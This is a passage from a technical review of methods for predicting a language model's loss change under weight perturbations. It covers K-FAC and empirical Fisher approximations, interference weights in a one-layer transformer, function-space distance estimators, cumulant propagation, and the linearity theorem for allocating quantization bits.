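If G is the identity matrix, the estimate becomes ½ tr(ΔW A ΔWᵀ), which is half the average of ‖ΔW a‖². That average is the mean squared error in the layer's output, which GPTQ and many other quantizers minimize. Computing the estimate requires no backward pass, but it treats equal errors in different output coordinates as equally harmful, and it is no longer in nats, so it can't be used to compare layers fairly. *FastKron* (2026) describes a compromise that replaces G with a matrix from the surrounding module. For example, for the matrix that produces attention queries, the second moment of the keys can replace G,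 because attention scores are products of queries and keys.

Including G has helped in practice, though not consistently. Song and colleagues compared methods that attach small correction matrices to a model rounded to 2 bits. Rounding raised the loss of Qwen3-8B on held-out web pages by 0.230 nats. Three methods that set G to the identity reduced this increase to between 0.216 and 0.219, and one that used a diagonal approximation reduced it to 0.164. Switching from the identity to the full G in a variant of their own method lowered perplexity only from 19.13 to 19.04, a difference of 0.005 nats. The full G made a large difference only when they also fitted the corrections to the inputs that each layer receives in the rounded model.

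### Where the diagonal and K-FAC go wrong

K-FAC's independence assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, suppose a layer has one weight, and half the tokens have a squared input of 4 and a squared gradient of 1, while the other half have 1 and 4. The true average product is 4, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If large inputs instead coincide with large gradients, so that half the tokens have 4 and 4 and the rest have 1 and 1, the true average is 8.5, but K-FAC still gives 6.25.

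In *LSVD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. For each attention head's query matrix, they divided the trace of the empirical Fisher by the trace of its K-FAC approximation. The ratio was close to 1 for some heads, above 2 for others and nearly 3 in a few layers. For independent random noise in the weights, K-FAC would therefore underestimate the second-order term by a factor of almost three in some heads and be about right in others.

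One way to compress an attention matrix is to replace it with the product of two thinner matrices. K-FAC works well for choosing these within a single matrix. Multiplying W by square roots of A and G turns the estimated loss change into an ordinary sum of squares. The best thin approximation then follows from a standard decomposition, which splits the matrix into components of decreasing size. Across five models compressed to half their attention parameters, average accuracy on a science question benchmark was 73%, compared with 51% when the decomposition ignored A and G.

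Comparing components from different heads is harder because K-FAC's bias differs between heads, so Wang and colleagues went back to the unfactored empirical Fisher for that step. Removing a component is a known perturbation δ, and the second-order term is half the average of (gₙᵀδ)², where gₙ is the gradient on calibration passage n. Computing this takes one dot product per passage and no curvature matrix. In a test on three models with 8-bit weights and activations, choosing components by their K-FAC scores gave an average accuracy of 61.0%, hardly better than the 59.5% from keeping the same number of components everywhere. The empirical Fisher scores gave 68.9%, close to the uncompressed models' 70.3%.

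Each entry in the diagonal that *SFMP* uses is a direct average for one weight, so the diagonal avoids K-FAC's bias between heads, but it ignores how errors in different weights combine. It suits simple rounding, where the errors are roughly independent. It would be much less suitable for low-rank approximations, where removing one component changes every weight in the matrix in a fixed pattern. K-FAC handles such changes better, provided its raw scores aren't compared across layers.

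### Tests against the true Hessian

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much error each replacement adds in networks whose Hessian is small enough to compute exactly. One of these networks had eight layers of 16 units and classified tiny images of handwritten digits. After it had trained for 1,000 passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix contributed 0.04% of K-FAC's total error, dropping the interactions between layers contributed 8%, and factoring each layer's block into A and G contributed 92%.

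A correction called EK-FAC removes part of that last error. It keeps the directions that A and G define but measures the curvature along each one directly, which takes one extra pass over the data according to *Under the Influence*. In Hong and colleagues' network, the correction accounted for 41 of the 92 percentage points. The shares may not carry over to predicting loss changes, because Hong and colleagues evaluated the inverse of each matrix, which they needed for estimating how removing a training example would affect the model. An inverse depends heavily on directions of low curvature, which contribute little to the second-order term of a typical perturbation.

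Yusupov and colleagues compared the matrices themselves. They show that the empirical Fisher exactly equals a long sum of Kronecker products, and they approximate it by keeping only the largest terms, then replacing the diagonal with its exact values. Unlike K-FAC, which uses one product per layer, their approximation sums several products and covers groups of layers together, so it includes interactions between layers. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights, not the square of that number.

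The test used a two-layer network with about 8,000 weights, trained on synthetic data. The score, R², is 100% for an exact copy of the Hessian and 0% for a matrix of zeros.

| Kronecker products kept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exact diagonal | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 29.9% |
| With the exact diagonal | 17.8% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 36.1% | 42.3% |

Even the best version approximates the Hessian only roughly. Its R² of 42.3% means that the error, measured over all entries, is 76% as large as the Hessian. Some of that error may come from using observed labels rather than from keeping too few products, but the test doesn't separate the two causes.

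No exact Hessian was available for the language models, so the test was whether large values in the approximation coincided with fragile layers. It used four models with 350 million to 7 billion weights and rounded one type of matrix at a time to 4 bits, in every block except the first and last three. In three of the models, rounding the attention value matrices raised the perplexity most per weight. In OLMo2-1B, rounding the last matrix of the MLP did. The approximation had its largest values for these same matrices. It also correctly identified which pairs of an attention matrix and an MLP matrix did the most extra damage when rounded together, and these pairs involved the value matrix. For a model with a billion weights, building a version of the approximation with one Kronecker product took 40 minutes on one GPU.

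These comparisons between patterns hold per weight. Value matrices are often small, so comparing the total damage can give quite a different result. When Yusupov and colleagues set 90% of the weights in one type of matrix in Qwen2.5-7B to zero, accuracy fell on average by 34 percentage points if they pruned the MLP's gate matrices, but by only 3 points if they pruned the value matrices.

### A good copy of the Hessian can give a bad estimate

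The only curvature that affects a perturbation's second-order term is the curvature along the perturbation's direction. In the earlier example with two weights, keeping only the Hessian's diagonal of 4 and 2 gives an R² of 91%, far better than anything in the table above, but for the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) it gives a second-order term of 0.03 instead of 0.02. Changing the 4 to a 2 lowers the R² to 73% but gives the correct 0.02. Which matrix is better depends on the perturbation, so measuring how closely a matrix matches the Hessian can't replace testing its predictions against actual loss changes.

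Even the exact Hessian describes the loss only near the original weights. Yusupov and colleagues found one clear exception to their pattern, the attention output matrix, which writes the result of attention into the residual stream. Their approximation gave it low values in all four models, but rounding or pruning it together with an MLP matrix raised perplexity noticeably. They suggest that the MLPs depend on a few very large values in the residual stream, and that 4-bit rounding is coarse enough to disturb those values even though the loss is nearly flat for tiny weight changes. If that is right, a more accurate Hessian would not have predicted the damage either.

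## For which weights can the loss change be computed exactly?

A short formula gives the exact loss change for any weight that affects the output only by adding something to a single logit, however large the perturbation. Softmax is then the only step between the weight and the loss, and its effect is easy to calculate. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the formula to a small transformer that they had rewritten so that more than a third of its weights were of this kind. They wanted to distinguish the connections that improve a model's predictions from those that are side effects of packing many connections into few numbers.

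### Virtual weights

The transformer has one block and about 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, its residual stream is 256 numbers wide, and it has four attention heads. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats. Unlike nearly all large language models, it has no normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters other layers. Without them, multiplying the matrices along a path gives connections of fixed strength.

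Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. For example, the token "IN" has an embedding of 256 numbers, and the logit for "E" has 256 unembedding weights. Their dot product is one virtual weight. It is the amount that "IN" adds directly to the logit for "E" whenever "IN" is the current token.

The MLP needs different treatment because its neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues trained a substitute called a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They add the approximation error back to the logits as a separate correction at each token and don't assign it to any virtual weight.

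The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times as many as the original. Its inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, which gives the following counts:

| Connection | Virtual weights | Acts on a single logit? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million | Yes |
| Input to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million | Yes |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million | Yes |
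| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million | No |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million | No |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 104.9 million | No |

### The one-logit formula

Suppose a virtual weight w adds sw to the logit of token j, where s is the strength of the source. This strength is 1 for the current token, the activation for a feature, and the total attention to the source token for a connection through an attention head.

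The loss at one position is log Z minus the logit of the correct token, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Removing the weight multiplies token j's term in that sum by e^(−sw). The term makes up a share p of the sum, where p is the probability the model gives to j, so the whole sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)). Therefore

loss change = log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the correct token

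The extra term sw appears because removing the weight also lowers the correct token's logit. The formula is exact because s doesn't depend on w.

For p = 0.2 and sw = 1, the exact loss change and the two Taylor estimates are:

| | Exact | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| j is not the correct token | −0.135 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| j is the correct token | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The first-order estimate of the loss change is −p·sw, plus sw if j is correct. The second-order estimate adds ½p(1 − p)(sw)². This term is 0.08 here and reduces the error from 0.065 to 0.015.

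If j comes next a fraction f of the time in contexts like this one, removing the weight changes the average loss by f − 0.135. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. This threshold lies between the probabilities the model gives j with the weight (0.2) and without it (0.084).

Turner and colleagues call the average loss change over the data a weight's helpfulness, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit raises "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The extra sw term therefore never applies, and removing the weight would lower the loss slightly every time "IN" appears. They call connections like this interference weights.

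Training can leave a harmful virtual weight in place because it can't adjust virtual weights one at a time. With everything else fixed, the loss is a convex function of any weight that acts on a single logit. If the slope at the weight's current value were zero, the loss would already be at its minimum, so a weight whose removal lowers the loss must have a nonzero slope. Training pushes the slopes toward zero only for the 2.9 million original weights, each of which contributes to thousands of virtual ones. The zero-gradient assumption behind Optimal Brain Damage therefore has no basis for virtual weights, even in a fully trained model.

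### Estimating how far the predictions move

Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. For weights that don't act directly on a logit, it also takes a lot of computation. Turner and colleagues therefore use a second score, effectiveness, which estimates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. If a is the list of the weight's effects on all the logits, then

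effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Varₚ(a) is the variance of those effects across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over the text. The score uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If a weight acts on only one logit, its effect is sw on that logit's token, which has probability p, and zero on the others, so the variance of the effect is p(1 − p)(sw)². In the example above, half of this variance is 0.08, the same as the second-order term in the loss estimate, while the exact KL divergence is 0.065. Like any estimate of the KL divergence, effectiveness can't show whether removing the weight would raise or lower the loss.

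Effectiveness takes much less computation than helpfulness. For a weight that acts on one logit, effectiveness equals ½w² E[s²p(1 − p)]. The average doesn't depend on w, so one pass over the text can collect the averages for every pair of source and logit, and multiplying each average by ½w² gives the weight's score. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens.

For "IN", the score ranks the misleading connection much lower. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The weight to "E" rises to second place, behind the weight to "T", which is more likely than "E" to follow "IN".

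### Features and attention scores

A transcoder feature outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, the output's slope is zero, so a Taylor estimate would assign no effect to any weight feeding an inactive feature. Suppose the threshold is 1, the feature's input is 0.6, and one weight contributes −0.8 to that input. Removing the weight raises the input to 1.4 and turns the feature on, which the Taylor estimate would miss.

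Turner and colleagues avoid this error by subtracting the weight's contribution from the input and reapplying the threshold. The difference between the old and new outputs, Δf, is exact even if the feature switches on or off. Multiplying Δf by the feature's weights to the logits gives the list of effects a, which goes into the variance formula. A version of the score that ignored interactions between logits, much like keeping only a Hessian's diagonal, correlated less well with helpfulness.

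In a one-layer model, the loss change for these weights also has an exact formula:

loss change = log(Σₖ pₖ e^(−aₖ)) + aₜ

Here aₖ is the weight's effect on logit k, and t is the correct token. If only one aₖ is nonzero, this reduces to the one-logit formula. Otherwise, the sum runs over all 4,096 tokens for each weight at each position where the feature changes, so measuring helpfulness takes much more computation for these families.

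The algebra of the one-logit formula also gives the change in a head's attention when one score changes, because attention uses softmax too. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to one earlier position, and a virtual weight contributes 1 to that position's score. Removing the weight lowers that position's share to 8.4% and multiplies every other position's share by 1.145. The head's output moves away from what that position supplies and toward what the others supply. If every position supplies the same thing, the output doesn't change.

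The new attention pattern is exact for one use of the weight, but the rest of the calculation is approximate. The calculation assumes that no feature switches on or off when the attention pattern changes, and it treats repeats of the same token as separate. It also leaves out the covariance between the effects of different features, and between those effects and the head's direct effect on the logits. In principle, the effectiveness scores for attention weights are therefore the least reliable of the six families.

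### Tests against the measured loss

To test the score, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on separate text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by 0.0107 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.0702 nats. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every fraction removed. The loss was much higher when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is roughly the number of weights in the original model.

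These results mainly test the ranking, but they also allow a rough check on the size of the scores. In the 70% cut, every removed weight scored below 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so the scores add up to at most 0.030 nats. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.23 nats for the 85% cut. The measured loss increases are about a third of these limits, so they are compatible with the scores, but the check is weak because the true sums could be well below the limits.

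For a more direct comparison, they took 1,111 weights from the six families and measured how much removing each one changed the average loss over a billion tokens. They oversampled the extremes of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. At the top, every weight was helpful, and the most effective helpful weight in each family scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. A high score is therefore good evidence that removing a weight would raise the loss, but a moderate score is little help in predicting whether the loss would rise or fall.

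A second, random sample of 7,765 weights showed how many more weights could be pruned with a better score. About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful, though many of the averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. Keeping every helpful weight would leave a model with far more weights than the original. But Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% for 99%. These figures are based on sums of loss changes measured one weight at a time, so they don't predict the loss after removing all the other weights together.

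### Removing many weights together

The one-logit formula shows how inaccurate such a sum can be. Suppose two weights each add 1 to the same wrong token's logit, and the token's probability is 0.2. Removing either weight alone changes the loss by −0.135, and adding the two changes gives −0.270. Putting their combined contribution of 2 into the formula gives −0.190. The sum is 42% too large because removing the first weight lowers the token's probability, so removing the second reduces the loss by less.

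Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, used the loss change from removing a single weight as a standard for judging scores that need less compute. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, objected that this standard ignores interactions between weights. They rebuilt the toy model, which has 16,384 virtual weights, and trained a ranking directly on the loss with many weights removed at once. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full model had, while the low-compute scores ordered the interference weights poorly. But training the ranking requires running altered models, which is the main thing a prediction is meant to avoid.

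### Normalization and depth

The one-logit formula does not hold with normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing one contribution changes that size, which rescales all the other contributions and so changes every logit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small while holding the scaling fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect, but zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalization. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a head changes the scaling in a way that offsets, on average, about 30% of the head's direct effect.

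Depth is still a problem without normalization. Baroni and colleagues also used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the residual stream before each block, and these estimates were no more accurate in the version without normalization. They suspect that the model's other nonlinear steps are the cause. Later layers can also change their output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate. In a deep model without normalization, the loss change from perturbing a direct connection to a logit can still be computed exactly, but only if everything else stays fixed, including the signals that the same source sends to later layers.

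The number of virtual weights also grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues mention transcoders with tens of millions of features, which would have at least 10¹⁴ feature pairs to score.

### Virtual weights and real edits

No change to the original model's weights removes just one virtual weight. Changing one entry of a token's embedding alters the token's attention scores and its virtual weights to nearly every logit and feature. Turner and colleagues make the same point when they compare their method with pruning. Their pruned model exists only in expanded form, so the loss increases of 0.0107 and 0.0702 nats don't predict the effect of pruning 70% or 85% of the original weights.

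The one-logit formula does apply to one group of ordinary weights, the entries of the unembedding matrix. Each entry is multiplied by one number in the final vector, and the result is added to one logit. If rounding changes the entry by δ and the number is x, the logit changes by δx, so replacing sw with −δx in the formula gives the exact loss change. This works with any number of layers and with normalization, because the layers and normalization come before the unembedding. It fails if the model uses the same matrix to embed its input tokens, as some models do, because the change then also affects the input embeddings. In the one-layer model, the unembedding matrix holds about 1.05 million of the 2.9 million weights.

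## Can the change be estimated without any data?

The one-logit formula needs the strength of the source and the probability of the token at every position, which requires running the original model on text. Two lines of research try to avoid running the model on text. One replaces the text with a short summary recorded in advance, such as the mean and covariance of the network's inputs. The other assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and calculates the average output from the weights. Unlike both, data-free quantization based on the linearity theorem still runs perturbed models on random tokens. Researchers have tested the summary and Gaussian approaches only on small networks, and neither can yet predict a loss change in nats for a large language model.

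### Function space distance

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, estimate how far apart two networks' outputs are on average. If z₀ and z₁ are the outputs of the original and changed networks for the same input, the usual version is

function space distance = ½ E‖z₁ − z₀‖²

where E is the average over the data. KL divergence can take the place of the squared difference.

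Like the KL divergence, this distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a change helps. Suppose a network should output 1 but outputs 0.8, and the loss is half the squared error. Raising the output to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.015, and reducing it to 0.7 raises the loss by 0.025. The distance is 0.005 both times. For this loss, the exact relation is

loss change = distance + E[(z₀ − y)·(z₁ − z₀)]

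where y is the correct output. The second term can be positive or negative. It vanishes if the original network's errors are uncorrelated with the changes in its output, and then the distance equals the loss change.

For a perturbation of any size, the KL divergence equals the expected loss change if the next token follows the original model's probabilities. The two differ on text where the model is over- or underconfident. The squared distance between logits is a worse estimate of the loss change. Adding 1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens produces a distance of 2,048 but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

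### Linearizing the activation functions only

The second-order Taylor estimate can also be applied to function space distance, using the Hessian of the distance. For the squared distance, this is equivalent to treating every output as a linear function of the weights. Dhawan and colleagues suspected that this linearization was the main reason such estimates did poorly, since even the exact second-order version failed in several of their examples.

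Their alternative is called LAFTR, for Linearized Activation Function Trick. It linearizes only the activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps between one weight matrix and the next. Suppose a layer of the original network receives activations a₀, computes s₀ = W₀a₀ + b₀, and passes φ(s₀) to the next layer. In the changed network the weights are W₁ = W₀ + ΔW, the constants b₀ have moved by Δb, and the incoming activations have already shifted by Δa. The layer's sums therefore shift by

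Δs = ΔW a₀ + W₁ Δa + Δb

This step is exact except for any error in Δa from earlier layers. The next layer receives a shift of about φ′(s₀) Δs, where φ′(s₀) is the slope of the activation function at its original input. Starting with Δa = 0 at the input and repeating these two steps for each layer gives the approximate change in the output.

Linearizing in the weights gives the same recursion with W₀ in place of W₁, which leaves out ΔW Δa, the effect of the changed weights on the changed activations. For example, a network with two layers, one weight per layer and no activation functions outputs its input x when both weights are 1. If both weights fall to 0.5, the output becomes 0.25x, a change of −0.75x. Linearizing in the weights adds two separate effects of −0.5x to get −x, which makes the squared distance 78% too large. LAFTR computes a shift of −0.5x at the first layer and −0.5x + 0.5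 × (−0.5x) = −0.75x at the second, which is exact. The error from linearizing in the weights grows with depth. If ten such weights in a row each fall by 10%, the output falls by 65%, but the linear estimate is a fall of 100%.

LAFTR is inaccurate when a ReLU unit switches on or off, as a Taylor estimate is when a transcoder feature crosses its threshold. The ReLU activation function passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so if a unit's input moves from 0.2 to −0.3, its output falls by 0.2, but LAFTR predicts a fall of 0.5.

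### Replacing the data with a summary

LAFTR as described still needs the original activations for every input. Dhawan and colleagues remove this requirement for ReLU networks, where the slope is always 0 or 1. During the last pass of training, they record how often each unit is active. They then replace the real pattern of active units with independent coin flips at those rates. The resulting network is linear in its inputs, so the distance depends only on means and covariances:

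½ E‖Δz‖² = ½ ‖E[Δz]‖² + ½ tr Cov(Δz)

Here Δz is the change in the output. A single pass carries the means and covariances of a₀ and Δa through the layers and returns the distance. Besides the weights, the method stores one number per unit and the mean and covariance of the inputs, so it is data-free only after these statistics have been recorded.

The coin flips also introduce an error because they are independent of the input, whereas a real unit is active exactly when its input is positive. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, the average ReLU output is 0.40, but using a fair coin to decide whether the unit is active gives an average of 0.

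Dhawan and colleagues compared the estimates with the true distance for pairs of small image classifiers saved during training. LAFTR's estimates were closer to the true distance than those from linearizing in the weights. LAFTR also ranked the pairs more accurately, and its advantage grew with the number of layers, as the ten-weight example would suggest.

The distance was then used as a penalty to stop a network from forgetting old tasks while it learned new ones. On handwritten digits, learned a few classes at a time, average accuracy was 63.1% with a penalty based on the Fisher diagonal, 80.6% with a Kronecker-factored one, and 99.7% with the coin-flip network. When both methods could use stored training examples, linearizing in the weights and the coin-flip network each scored 99.5%. Avoiding weight-space linearization therefore doesn't explain all of the gain, and the result suggests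 that the diagonal approximation caused much of the first penalty's low accuracy. On a harder set of photographs, again with stored examples, LAFTR scored 78.3% and linearizing in the weights scored 77.6%. Replacing LAFTR's real activation patterns with coin flips lowered its score to 73.3%.

In a further experiment, closer to predicting a loss change, Dhawan and colleagues estimated how much the loss on a training example would change if a regression network with two hidden layers had to unlearn it without disturbing its other outputs. They tested 50 examples from each of five datasets, using the true distance as the reference and then each approximation. The coin-flip estimates had linear correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the reference values, compared with 0.36 to 0.97 for the Fisher diagonal. The rank correlations varied more, from 0.83 to 0.99, and on two datasets a method that linearizes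 in the weights but uses all the data did better.

### Extending the method to transformers

A transformer's attention and normalization layers have no simple on-off pattern like ReLU's. *Approximating Function Space Distance for Continual Learning in Transformers* (2026) therefore generalizes LAFTR to LIFTR, the Linearized Function Trick. LIFTR linearizes each step of the forward pass and gives each type of layer its own rule for updating the means and covariances, using activation statistics recorded beforehand. An attention layer multiplies its attention pattern by value vectors, and both can change when the weights are perturbed. A linear approximation drops the product of these two changes, so LIFTR loses some of the exactness that LAFTR has for purely linear networks.

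In the experiments, a transformer learned a sequence of tasks in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). A version of LIFTR that samples from the recorded distributions performed nearly as well as a penalty computed from the real data. It beat the methods that linearize in the weights, and its accuracy declined more slowly with depth than theirs did. Dhawan's accompanying code, *LIFTR*, gives an example configuration with two blocks, a width of 512, four attention heads and 115 possible outputs. This model has roughly four million weights, while an eight-billion-weight language model has about two thousand times as many, and its inputs are far more regular than ordinary text.

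### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no recorded statistics. It uses a particular network's weights to estimate that network's average output over Gaussian inputs. The networks are MLPs whose layers all have the same width n, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n.

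The method, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The calculation starts with the cumulants of the inputs, updates them at each layer, and ends with the mean of the output.

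Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms. An activation function is harder because it mixes cumulants of different orders. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian inputs, and drop the small terms. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the Gaussian formula gives an output mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so it avoids the error that the coin flips cause. Each unit in the next layer sums many such outputs with random weights, so in a wide network the sum is again close to Gaussian.

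The highest order tracked, K, determines both the accuracy and the amount of computation. Covariances between different units are typically around 1/√n, so the terms the method drops shrink as the network gets wider. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues had to separately handle terms that repeat a unit. Without this and a related correction, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

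The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running random inputs through the network and averaging the outputs. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error target, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. In networks of width 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight layers, the version that tracks cumulants up to order four was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because its code isn't optimized.

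The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the output measured how often a value exceeded 3, and they gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around two in a million, the method's relative error was under 30%, while that many samples would usually contain no such event.

They also estimated a loss that compares two networks, which is the closest of their experiments to a function space distance. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to reproduce the outputs of a random "teacher" network of width 16. Training on the estimated loss worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One explanation they offer is that the method's guarantees hold only for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns.

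Predicting a small loss change would be harder than estimating a single average. Sampling has an advantage because both models can be evaluated on the same text, so much of the noise cancels when their losses are subtracted. To predict a loss change of 0.01 nats from two cumulant estimates, their errors would have to cancel in the same way or be much smaller than 0.01 nats.

### From random networks to language models

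A language model's depth alone may not prevent the method from working. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. A transformer with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 has 64 attention and MLP layers, so its ratio of depth to width is the same as that of a network with four layers and a width of 256. But the conjecture covers only random MLPs, and adapting the method to random transformers was still an open project in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025).

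A more serious problem is that training can make high-order cumulants important. Suppose three signals each equal 1 or −1, and training has made their product always 1. Every mean is 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so a method that stops at covariances treats the signals as independent. Their sum is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 2 only 12% of the time, so a unit that responds to sums above 2 would be active about twice as often as predicted. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights can be arbitrary.

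Real text is another obstacle because nobody has a formula for the distribution of sentences, whereas the cumulants of a Gaussian input are known. The loss also depends on which token comes next, so knowing the distribution of the model's outputs isn't enough to estimate how the loss changes.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's plan for trained networks depends on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every architecture has an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, if it is given a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights. The estimator has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally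 defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

ARC illustrates the benefit with an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

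In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC proposes building the explanation during training. An algorithm would update the explanation after each training step so that it always indicates which high-order cumulants to track. Alternatively, the explanation could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

Estimating the change without any data is still mostly a plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. The essay also accepts that the distribution of real inputs has to be learned from samples. One would fit a model of the data, then calculate the network's average output over that model. This approach would still need text, but one wouldn't have to run the network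 on it. When the essay was written, ARC had spent very little time on this part of the problem.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks that neural networks very likely have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, Christiano writes, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems is to run it, because nobody can predict this by analysing the model mechanistically.

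## Do the errors of separate layers add up?

A model with 32 layers and three possible bit widths for each has far too many configurations to test, but testing each layer separately at each width takes only 96 measurements. If the loss change from rounding several layers is the sum of their separate loss changes, those measurements can predict the loss change for every configuration. Most methods for allocating bits rely on this assumption, called additivity. Malinovskii and colleagues gave conditions under which it holds, in what they call the linearity theorem. Other researchers have found compressed models for which it fails badly.

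### The linearity theorem

The theorem uses the relative error of each layer. If rounding changes a weight matrix W by ΔW, its squared relative error is

t² = E‖ΔW‖² / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and E is the average over any randomness in the rounding. An error one tenth the size of the matrix has t = 0.1 and t² = 0.01. For small errors, the theorem gives

expected perplexity ≈ original perplexity + Σₗ αₗtₗ²

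The coefficient αₗ depends on layer l but not on the rounding method. There are three assumptions:

- The original weights are at a local minimum of the perplexity, so its gradient is zero. This is unnecessary if the rounding errors average to zero for every weight.
- The perplexity is a smooth function of the weights near that point.
- The Hessian entries that link different layers are negligible, and within each layer the curvature is the same in every direction.

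The proof starts from the second-order Taylor estimate, whose first-order term vanishes at the minimum. The assumption about the Hessian removes every interaction between weights, so each layer contributes ½hₗ‖ΔWₗ‖², where hₗ is that layer's curvature. Writing this in terms of the relative error gives αₗ = ½hₗ‖Wₗ‖².

The theorem sums increases in perplexity rather than changes in loss. For small changes, both sums give the same prediction because the increase in perplexity is proportional to the change in loss. For large changes, the predictions differ. For example, if perturbing either of two layers alone raises the perplexity from 6 to 9, adding the increases predicts a perplexity of 12 when both are perturbed, while adding the loss changes predicts 13.5.

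### Measuring the coefficients

Malinovskii and colleagues estimate αₗ without computing the curvature. They add Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, plot the rise in perplexity against t², and fit a line through the origin. The slope of that line is αₗ.

For example, suppose a model has a perplexity of 6 and three layers of equal size, A, B and C, with coefficients of 1, 3 and 10. Rounding to 2, 3 or 4 bits gives a t² of about 0.12, 0.035 or 0.01, which is roughly what the best grids achieve for Gaussian weights. Two configurations that average 3 bits compare as follows:

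| | A (α = 1) | B (α = 3) | C (α = 10) | Predicted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits everywhere | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 6.49 |
| 2, 3 and 4 bits | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 6.325 |

Moving one bit from A to C reduces the predicted loss change from 0.079 to 0.053 nats.

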